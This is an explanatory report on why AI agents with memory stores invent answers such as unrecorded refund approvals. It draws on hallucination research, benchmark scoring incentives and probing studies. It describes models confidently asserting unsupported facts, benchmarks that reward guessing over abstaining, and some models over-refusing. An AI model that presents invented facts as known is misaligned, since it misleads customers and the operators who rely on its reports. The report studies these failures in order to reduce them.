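# Why AI agents invent answers when their stored memory is incomplete or contradictory

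## How an agent stores and uses memory, and what counts as a hallucination about it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can use tools, keep records and take actions as well as write replies. Shops use agents to deal with customers, and software firms use them to write code. The vendor is the company that trains the model and sells access to it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the operator is the company that builds an agent on the model and puts it to use. Many operators give their agents a memory, made up of notes about customers, tasks and past decisions that the model reads before it acts. When notes are missing or contradict each other, the model often still gives a confident answer. Researchers call many such answers hallucinations, though they do not agree on what the word covers.

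### What the model receives

A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it keeps nothing from the exchange once it has finished. OpenAI describes each request for text as independent and stateless, and developers who follow Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* resend the whole conversation with every request. A customer who asks "and the other one?" gets a sensible reply because the operator's software sent the earlier messages along with the new one. Anthropic also lets developers write the model's earlier replies themselves. The model can then be given a conversation in which it appears to have made a promise it never made, and it has no record of its own to check against.

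Some vendors offer features that hide the resending. OpenAI can store a conversation and attach it to each new request, and Anthropic is testing threads that expire five minutes after the last request. The model still works only from the text it receives, whether the developer or the vendor supplies it. A developer who chains replies together through OpenAI pays for all the earlier text again, as input, with each new request.

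Everything the model gets for one response is its context: instructions, conversation, results from tools, notes. The context has a maximum length, the context window, and OpenAI counts the model's own output against it too. Years of correspondence with thousands of customers will not fit. Operators therefore keep records outside the model, in a memory store, and software fetches a few entries when a request comes in. (When a single conversation outgrows the window, software can replace the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction.)

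The model also has parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. This includes facts such as that York is a city in the north of England, or that shops usually refund damaged goods. Parametric knowledge is the same in every call, and an operator cannot correct it by editing a line, as one can in a file. The model has learned a great deal about how shops word refund approvals, but nothing about whether a particular shop approved a particular customer's refund last Tuesday, so an invented answer about that refund can sound exactly like a real one.

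### Write, update, retrieve, answer

Stored memory goes through a cycle of four steps, which *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separates to trace errors to their origin.

A language model does most of the writing to an agent's memory. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a ready-made memory service called AgentCore Memory, and AWS's *How it works* gives the default prompts in full. One prompt instructs a model to read a conversation and list facts about the user, drawing only on the user's own messages and including only what the user stated or what "can be logically inferred". Ordinary code then saves the list. The whole process runs in the background while the agent does other work. According to AWS's *Memory*, the operator cannot choose the model that extracts the facts in the version AWS manages, so the model that writes an entry may differ from the one that reads it.

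Next, the system has to reconcile the new fact with what it already holds. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) described a memory system in which code fetched the ten most similar existing entries and a model chose whether to add the new fact, merge it into an old entry, delete an old entry that it contradicted, or change nothing. Code then carried out the choice. In April 2026 the company behind the system dropped merging and deletion, so Mem0 now only adds entries. The company says the old step was slow and lost information, because overwriting sometimes erased key details of the original fact and deletion sometimes removed things that would matter later. It reports that Mem0's score on LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, rose from 67.8 to 94.4 with the redesign. The company changed its retrieval method in the same release, so the gain does not show that adding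 alone is better.

AWS takes the same approach. Its default prompt tells the model to create a new entry when a new fact contradicts an old one, and to leave the old entry unchanged. This is reasonable, because nobody can recover an entry that the model deletes by mistake. But the contradiction stays in the store until a later call, when another model has to resolve it while answering a customer.

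Code does most of the work of retrieval, the selection of entries for the context. The software converts the customer's message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. It then picks the entries whose embeddings are closest to the message's. By default, AWS takes up to ten entries from each category of memory and inserts them into the context before the model starts to reason. A neural network computes the embeddings, but the procedure selects entries only for their similarity to the message and doesn't check whether they answer the customer's question.

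The context can also include rule files, which set out a project's conventions and safety limits. Coding agents often have these files, and *Memorix* (2026) describes how the software inserts them in full before the loop begins. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model selects what to load. It requests a directory listing and then a file, and the operator's application fetches the file and returns the text. The application can refuse a request or alter the content before the model receives it.

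The model then answers using both the context and its weights, and a reader can't tell from the answer which one a given word came from.

### An invented shop

Take an invented case. An online shop runs a support agent with a memory store. An entry from March gives a customer's city as Leeds, and an entry from June gives York. The store has no entry on whether the shop approved a refund that the customer asked for. In November the customer writes again, the software retrieves what it can, and the model receives this:

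```
You are the support agent for an online shop. Help the customer
with the message below. Notes from earlier conversations:

- 12 March: The customer lives in Leeds.
- 20 June: The customer lives in York.

The customer's message: Have you approved my refund yet? And
please send the replacement kettle to my home.
```

The refund's status is a gap, meaning that the context lacks information the model needs to answer correctly. Nobody may have decided yet, the finance team may have recorded its decision in a system the agent cannot read, or the search may have missed an existing entry. The model cannot tell these cases apart, and no line such as "refund status: unknown" marks the gap. The instructions also don't cover missing notes, so the model follows its default behaviour.

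The two cities are a contradiction, meaning they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. A person reading the notes would guess that the customer moved, which would make the March note a stale entry, once true but now superseded, but the notes don't state this. *MemConflict* (2026), a framework for testing memory systems, treats an entry as useful for a question only if it is valid in time, factually correct and applicable to the context. The shop's notes could fail on any of these. Leeds may be out of date, York may be a mistake by the model that wrote the note, or both may be right, with York a term-time address that doesn't apply in November. The dates help, but the notes have them only because the operator's code added them.

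Suppose the model replies that the shop approved the refund on 3 November and that the money will arrive within five days. This is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the context. It is also a confabulation, a hallucination that fills in missing information. If the model replies that the kettle will go to Manchester, it has hallucinated without confabulating, because the notes did contain relevant information. If it replies that it has no record of a decision and will ask a colleague, it abstains. A model that says it has no note of any city commits a false abstention, because the context would have supported asking "Are you still in York?", which is a more useful reply.

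An agent can make the same error in an action as well as in text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page that has none. The click falsely implies that the button exists. Similarly, booking a courier to Leeds implies that the customer lives there.

### False, or merely unsupported

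The definition of hallucination above joins two criteria with "or", and each has its own history. As Liu and colleagues recount, machine translation researchers first used the word for output that was disconnected from the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, they increasingly used it to mean factual error. Liu and colleagues illustrate the conflict between these meanings with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is factually correct but contradicts the passage, so it is a hallucination only by the summarisation standard.

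Their remedy is to make every verdict depend on three things that somebody has to specify: a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world available to the model; and a policy for handling conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

Whether a claim counts as a hallucination depends on the choice of reference world. If the reference world is the shop's payment ledger, "we approved your refund" is either true or false. If it is the memory store, the claim is unknown, and Liu and colleagues do not count unknown claims as hallucinations. That exclusion would be hard for a shop to accept, because its operator worries about an agent announcing refunds without evidence, whatever the ledger shows. The second half of the definition therefore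 covers such claims.

However, counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination is too strict. Suppose the agent adds that York is in North Yorkshire. This is true but appears in no note, so only a strict summariser would object. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as a hallucination if the model's training data do not support it, and accepts a correct claim found anywhere in those data, even when the document at hand omits it. That seems sensible for general knowledge, but it doesn't help with the refund, because no training data contain the shop's decision. When a fact concerns one customer or one task, the model could only have got it from the context, so the right test is whether the context supports it.

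### One word, two nearly opposite uses

Two classifications from 2026 use the word "confabulation" in different senses, and a reader who confuses them will conclude the opposite of what the evidence supports.

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a contribution to the machine learning conference ICML, divide memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. They use omission for cases where the model honestly signals that retrieval has failed. If commission and distortion have their ordinary meanings, commission would be asserting something that never happened, and distortion would be misreporting something that did. They ran Qwen3-32B, a model with openly available weights, on the 500 questions of LongMemEval, and three annotators labelled the results. They found that confabulation errors occur even when the correct answer is already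 in the context.

The annotators agreed closely (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the labels are at least repeatable. The system answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, and we don't know how often a stronger one would fail in each way. Still, it made some errors even with the answer in front of it, which is enough to support Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya's practical conclusion that better retrieval cannot fix everything.

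In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve "hallucination" for confident incorrectness, so a model that expresses doubt is not hallucinating. They then repeat the question with different wording, instructions and settings, but without adding information. If the model answers any version correctly, the knowledge was accessible and the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. If the model answers no version correctly and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. This is close to the clinical meaning, in which a patient fills a gap in memory with a false story without intending to deceive.

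The two schemes classify errors in the shop example differently. Suppose the model answers "Leeds" to one wording of a question and "York" to another, and York is right. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya would call this confabulation because the answer was in the context, but by the logic of Kim and colleagues it is a semantic illusion. An invented refund is confabulation by Kim and colleagues' test, because no rewording can recover a decision that was never in the context, but it falls outside the pattern that Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya describe under that name. This report uses "confabulation" to mean content supplied where information is missing, which matches Kim and colleagues' usage and the clinical one. However, Kim and colleagues tested trivia questions with no documents attached, so the information missing in their experiments is missing from the model's weights, whereas in the shop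 example it is missing from the context.

The study tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the questions that the models got wrong were confabulations and 62% were semantic illusions. Adding an instruction that invited the model to write "I don't know" if uncertain cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. This drop overstates the improvement, because a question no longer counted as a confabulation if the model admitted doubt even once under any of the tested conditions. The result shows that the models could be led to admit doubt on most of these questions, but not that they would do so reliably.

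### A lucky guess and a faithful mistake

Most answers fail both tests or pass both. The instructive ones are in the middle rows.

| The agent's answer | What is the case | Judged against the world | Judged against the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We approved your refund" | The shop refused it | False | Unsupported |
| "We approved your refund" | The shop approved it this morning | True | Unsupported |
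| "The kettle will go to York" | The customer lives in Leeds and the June entry is wrong | False | Supported |
| "I have no record of a decision" | The shop refused the refund | True | Supported |

Kim and colleagues would record the lucky guess as a correct answer, but this report counts it as a confabulation because the model would have written the same sentence if the shop had refused the refund. Suppose the shop approves nine refunds in ten. An agent that always announces approval will be right 90% of the time without reading anything about them. It will score highly on a test that measures only correctness, but one customer in ten will be wrongly told that the shop approved their refund.

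Guessing can also make the rewording test credit a model with knowledge it doesn't have. If a model with no information picks yes or no at random each time and its first answer is wrong, it will still answer at least one of ten further versions of the question correctly about 999 times in 1,000, and so be classed as having known the answer all along. This hardly matters for trivia, because people and models rarely guess an obscure name by chance, but it matters more for a shop, because many customer questions have yes-or-no answers.

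The faithful mistake is harder to classify. Suppose that in June the customer mentioned visiting a sister in York, and the model that writes the notes wrongly inferred that the customer lived there, which can happen when its instructions allow inferred facts. Five months later the answering model reads "The customer lives in York" and repeats it, and the kettle goes to the wrong city. The sentence is false, so it is a hallucination by the definition above. It is not a confabulation, because nothing was missing from the entry the answering model read. The error occurred in the write step, and a better answering model would have repeated it too. Finding the error requires comparing the entry with the conversation it came from, which is possible only if the store keeps the entry's provenance, meaning who or what wrote it, when, and on what evidence.

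## Why training and testing reward a guess over "I don't know"

The agent in the invented shop could have replied that it had no record of a decision on the refund. Chatbots often guess instead, even on simple questions. In November 2025 researchers asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for context or said it didn't know.

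*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with this exchange and offers a two-part explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text, and it comes out making up facts it had no way to learn. Later training could remove the habit, but the tests that vendors use to compare models give no credit for admitting ignorance. The article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

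### Writing true statements and recognising them

Falsehoods in the training text explain some errors, so Kalai and colleagues ask what errors a model would make if that text contained no falsehoods. They divide all plausible statements on a subject into valid ones and errors, then imagine a quiz in which each item must be labelled as one or the other. Half the items follow the distribution of the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random.

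Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The researchers treat the model as accepting an item if that probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They call the task the is-it-valid problem, and they prove that for any model:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training text gives to the same statements.

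The factor of two arises because only half the quiz consists of errors. When the model accepts a wrong statement, its probability of writing that statement is above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of errors. The statement appears in the quiz with half that threshold probability, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate on the quiz. When the model rejects a valid statement, calibration requires it to give all the statements it rejects the same total probability as the training text does. The valid statements among them are too few, and each too improbable, to account for that total, so most of it falls on errors.

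Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave its accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would already have made that change.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no model can do better than chance on the quiz, so its error rate is one half. If people writing on the subject always state a date, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, less δ. This is close to the error rate of a blind guess, which is wrong 99.7% of the time. With spelling, a model can learn the pattern and make almost no mistakes in the quiz, so the bound doesn't imply that it will make any spelling errors.

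### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues adapt a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face a question whose answer it never saw. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear exactly once, the next item drawn has roughly a one-in-five chance of being new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small terms from this figure, which come to about two percentage points, plus δ, with 100 million training examples.

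The bound would hold even for a model with perfect memory, because the facts seen once serve only to estimate how many others are missing from the training text. The supplementary proof to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learner that memorises every answer in the training text, however rare, and picks at random when a question is new. Its error rate is almost exactly the share of facts seen once, so the bound can hardly be improved.

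The same learner shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. On a new question, it writes "I don't know" as often as people would if asked that question, and otherwise invents an answer. That frequency depends on what the writers of the training text knew, not on whether the learner has seen the fact.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. Most country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Academic references also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. The most important limit is that the theorems constrain only calibrated models. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors but be very badly calibrated.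 Training after pretraining can move a model in that direction, so something else must explain why models still guess.

### Scores that never favour abstention

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave a little.

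A test can instead deduct L points for a wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score p − (1 − p)L. For a model that is 30% sure:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining | Confidence at which answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | above 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | above 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | above 75% |

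The last column shows when the expected score for answering, p − (1 − p)L, is above zero. This requires p(1 + L) > L, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when p is greater than t = L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. Giving a reward of t for abstaining and no penalty for errors creates the same incentive.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy. But if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, o4-mini scores about −56 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

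Even with a penalty for wrong answers, an unsupported claim can still score better than abstaining. The shop agent that always announces approval, and is right nine times in ten, still averages 0.6 points per answer at a penalty of 3. Abstaining scores better only when the penalty exceeds 9, so an operator who wants the agent to abstain when it has no record has to score whether the context supports the answer as well as whether the answer is true.

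### An experiment with a simple safeguard

Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026 to see how scoring affects the choice of safeguards. The safeguard was a consistency check in which each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it replied "I don't know".

| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong | No answer |
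|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, because some of the answers it withheld were right. GPT-5's error rate fell by 30 percentage points and its accuracy by 7. Most operators would accept that tradeoff, but a vendor that judged the check by accuracy alone would drop it.

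The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, a format they call an open rubric. Nothing else indicates whether a model is taking an exam or advising a customer. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the gain did not come from abstaining, because the researchers had replaced the abstaining step with one that picked the better of the two answers.

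Stating a higher threshold made the models abstain more in all cases but one, but still not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. With no stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 72% of the questions it attempted and GPT-5 on about 53%, so both needed to become far more selective. These scores don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or represented their uncertainty internally and answered anyway.

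The experiment shows that accuracy scoring makes a useful safeguard look harmful. It is weaker evidence for the larger claim that accuracy scoring is why models guess. Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, and they give no example of a vendor rejecting a safeguard because it lowered a headline score.

### From the weights to the memory store

All this work concerns facts that a model might hold in its weights, which never include a customer's refund status. The theorem does not carry over directly to facts like that, though it might seem to apply to them even more strongly.

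An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, doesn't fit the shop well. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework defines truth only in terms of what the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it told the customer about an approval that had really happened. The framework also covers only text written without a prompt, so it cannot account for notes about a customer. The *Nature* version adds prompts and abstention, but its theorem about facts seen once still assumes answers that follow no pattern.

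Checking whether the shop's notes mention a refund follows a regular pattern, as spelling does. A model can't tell from a question about an obscure birthday whether the date was in its training text, but in the shop it has both notes in front of it, and both are about cities. It can learn to recognise that these notes do not support "We approved your refund". Once its quiz errors approach zero, the bound no longer implies any errors in writing. The theorem is compatible with a model that never invents a refund, so the invention must have another cause.

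Part of the cause may be what the training text leaves out. A support worker who wrote "we approved your refund on 3 November" had probably just looked at a ledger. The email may have ended up in the training text, almost certainly without the ledger. A model trained on many such emails learns to answer a question about a refund with a decision, even when it has been shown no evidence for one. This is conjecture, and Kalai and colleagues did not test it. They do concede that their theorem assumes the training text consists of ideal dialogues on the same questions that users ask, and they expect more errors where that assumption fails.

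The argument about scoring also applies to agents that rely on stored memory, because it does not depend on where a model gets its information. If a grader gives zero to "I have no record of a decision", any invented decision with a chance of being right scores better on average. A guess about a refund is also much more likely to be right than a guess about a birthday, because a refund is usually either approved or refused, while a birthday could be any of 365 days. Tests of agents at work create the same incentive. SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software, gives zero both to a faulty repair and to a reply expressing uncertainty.

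### What training for helpfulness adds

After pretraining, vendors train a model to behave as an assistant by showing it sample conversations and then reinforcing the replies that score well. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models penalise abstention just as benchmarks do, and that using a language model as the judge worsens the problem.

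WildBench is a test that takes conversations from real users and has language models grade the replies out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some faults, such as factual errors and hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" could score below an answer containing a hallucination. Nobody has shown that vendors train on this rubric, but a reward built on the same idea of helpfulness would favour an agent that announced a refund over one that reported a missing record.

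Training on human preferences can also discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues list it among the methods that have reduced hallucination, and OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a wrong answer below no answer. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), the effect of preference training on hallucination "remains debated". This may be because the effect depends on what the graders reward, which differs between vendors and over time.

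On SimpleQA, without any instruction about guessing, o4-mini declined to answer 2.6% of the questions and GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%. Among the four larger models, the share ranged from 1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. Such large differences between models of the same general kind suggest that training choices largely determine whether a model guesses by default. An instruction can override this default. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, it declined 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points and its error rate by 56.

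### The objection that the architecture is to blame

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the emphasis on incentives is a mistake because hallucination is inherent in the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They write that a transformer has to produce a next token whatever it is asked, so a model that "guesses" had no alternative. On their account, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of words is in its training text, not what the model knows. Better scoring could teach a model to write "I don't know" in certain places, but the model would have no basis for choosing the right ones.

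A model does have to produce text, but this proves little because "I don't know" is also text. The claim that it has no basis for abstaining is more serious, and the figures for GPT-5-mini allow a rough check. When free to decline, the model attempted 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it attempted another 61.7% of the questions and gained only 5.8 percentage points of correct answers. If its accuracy on the original questions stayed the same, it got about 9% of the newly attempted ones right. A model with no information about its own knowledge would have had about the same accuracy on both groups. GPT-5-mini's abstentions were far from perfect but matched the gaps in its knowledge closely enough to be useful.

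Ackermann and Emanuilov also offer evidence from a system they built, the Licensing Oracle, which checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. This is a good argument for checking claims against records where they exist, as a shop could check refunds against its ledger. But it does not show that a model needs such a check to learn to abstain.

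The *Nature* article does not cite this criticism. But three months before it appeared, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) had answered the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI adds that this does not require a large model. A small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas one with a little ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Even better models could not answer everything correctly, because some questions have no available answer. The question about the refund has none until somebody records a decision.

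Kalai and colleagues propose tests that state how confident an answer has to be, but they concede that this makes the tests less like ordinary use, because real users rarely state it. A model could learn to be careful only when a question comes with a scoring rule, which the shop's customer will not supply.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* falls between the two camps, arguing that flawed data and limits on what models can compute guarantee some hallucination, which incentives then amplify. The amplification matters more for the shop, because a model is well able to notice that a note is missing.

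### How much leading models guess now

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A separate hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part, out of all those it didn't get right.

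In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers would score a respectable 43 or so, but with a penalty of 9 they would score about −29. Two models in Google's Gemini 4 family have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, as one would expect from OpenAI's remark about Māori.

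Net scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on the previous version of the test early in 2026, with 33, and GPT-6 Astra first by September, with 44. The current version dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the current top score of 67 does not come from an easier test. Much of the improvement comes from knowing more, as the highest accuracy rose from 56% to 67% to 79% over the same period. But knowing more about law or health doesn't help an agent with a refund that nobody recorded. The hallucination rate is more relevant for an operator worried about gaps, and the model with the best net score is far from the best on it. Even this rate is indirect evidence, because the questions test what a model holds in its weights and come with no notes to consult.

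The incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticised have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its main intelligence index, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. These weights discourage blind guessing more than they appear to. If a model gets half the questions right and a tenth wrong, attempting one more raises its index score only if the answer is at least 56% likely to be right. The same index still marks answers to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, only as right or wrong.

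Vendors have started to advertise hallucination rates too. OpenAI included one in its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), archived copies of the page show that the rate changed from 4.2% to 2% later the same day, and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance.

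## What the model registers internally before it answers

An agent that announces a refund nobody recorded could have gone wrong in two ways. The model may have formed no internal sign that the decision was missing from the notes, or the sign may have formed but had too little effect on the reply. In the second case, the model already contains the information needed to prevent the error, and a better instruction or a small piece of software might make use of it. Researchers have looked inside models to tell the two cases apart. They have mostly studied models far smaller than today's leading ones, because the work requires access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

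### Reading the activations

A language model turns each token of its context into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts every list, partly using the lists for earlier tokens, so the last token's list reflects the whole context. These intermediate numbers are called hidden activations. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token it could write next.

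Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so researchers look for them with a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier. To build one for the shop, a researcher would collect thousands of prompts, half with a refund decision in the notes and half without. The researcher would run the model on each prompt and save the last token's activations (h) at one layer, before the model writes anything. A standard fitting procedure then finds a weight (w) for each number and a constant (b), so that this sum is high when the decision is missing and low when it is present:

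score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

If the score also separates prompts that weren't used in the fitting, the activations contain the information in a form that simple addition can extract. The model doesn't change at any point.

### Sufficient, missing or conflicting evidence

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used probes to study two problems very close to the shop's. They took 2,391 questions from three public collections and replaced the names in the answers with substitutes throughout the documents, so that a model could not answer from what it had learned in training. Each question came in three versions, each with five documents. In the answerable version, one document contained the answer and four were distractors that a keyword search had returned for the question. The insufficient version had five distractors. The conflicting version had two documents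 that gave different answers and three distractors.

The researchers ran 16 models, with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, and fitted a three-way probe to each layer. For each model they kept the layer that did best on a separate set of questions, then tested it on questions that neither step had used. For comparison, they asked the models directly, using four styles of prompt from earlier research. Random guessing would get a third of the cases right.

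The probes classified between 69% and 91% of the cases correctly, depending on the model. For ten of the 16 models, no prompt got above 36%. Many of those models simply answered every question, whatever the prompt said. Five of the 16 had never had training to follow instructions, so their failure says little about agents. The three models that did best with prompts are more informative:

| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct |
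|---|---|---|---|
| All cases right, best prompt | 82% | 80% | 67% |
| All cases right, probe | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Conflicts recognised, average of prompts | 58% | 76% | 44% |
| Conflicts recognised, probe | 84% | 94% | 90% |
| False-answer rate, average of prompts | 19% | 28% | 19% |
| False-answer rate, probe | 7% | 8% | 6% |

The false-answer rate is the share of insufficient and conflicting cases treated as answerable. Across all 16 models, the probe's rate ranged from 6% to 14%.

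With prompts, gpt-oss-20b recognised missing evidence in 94% of cases and OLMo-3.1-32B in 97%. Both models did worse with conflicting evidence, where the false-answer rates imply that they presented one of the two answers as undisputed in roughly a third of cases. OLMo also recognised only 41% of the answerable cases. Huq and colleagues say that larger models tend to refuse too much, which would make many of these errors false abstentions.

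The OLMo figures bear directly on whether the model detects the problem. If the probe recognised 90% of conflicts and the prompted model reported 44%, then in at least 46% of the conflicting cases the activations distinguished the conflict and the reply didn't mention it. For gpt-oss-20b the minimum is 26%. (The activations came from a plainer prompt than the replies did, so the comparison isn't exact.)

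Huq and colleagues' conclusion that prompting alone cannot fix these failures is too strong. The best prompt for gpt-oss-20b matched the probe overall. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), claude-haiku-4-5 filled 71% of unanswerable sub-questions with unsupported claims, and adding one sentence to the prompt cut that share to zero.

### What the probe may have learned

The probes were trained and tested on the same kind of data, so they could have learned patterns specific to that data set. Huq and colleagues checked for the obvious ones. A classifier given only which words appeared in the question and documents was 36% accurate, and probes trained on shuffled labels were 33% accurate.

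A probe could also score well by detecting repetition. The researchers made the conflicting document by copying the original and changing the answer, so only the conflicting version contains two nearly identical documents. When they reworded the documents by translating them into another language and back, the probes still got at least 80% right for the two models tested. This doesn't rule out repetition, because two near-copies stay alike after the same translation. In the shop, such a probe might flag two notes that both give York just as it would flag one that gives Leeds and one that gives York.

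The probes also did worse when conditions differed from those in training. When probes trained on five documents were tested on 20, accuracy fell from 86% to 81% for Qwen3-4B and from 84% to 68% for Llama-3.2-3B. Putting the question before the documents also lowered accuracy. On RAGTruth, a collection of more natural examples, four probes scored 84% to 92% without further training. But RAGTruth has no labels for conflicts. The probes also scored only 0.63 to 0.65 out of 1 on a measure that weights the common and rare classes equally, so they probably did much worse on the rare class.

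### From a signal to a reply

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model. The model may not use it when it writes the reply.

Huq and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of cases from different classes. They copied the activations at the probe's chosen layer from the first case into the model's processing of the second. Probes at later layers then tended to assign the second case to the first case's class. In instruction-trained models, this happened more than 70% of the time when the first case was insufficient or conflicting and the second was answerable. Copying from an answerable case into an insufficient one had a smaller effect.

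Between 63% and 83% of the replies also changed substantially in wording, so this layer affects what the model writes. But the copied activations carried everything about the donor case, including its subject, not only whether its evidence was sufficient. In a narrower test, the researchers added only the average difference between the classes. This moved some models towards refusing or reporting a conflict, but had no effect on two models that always answered.

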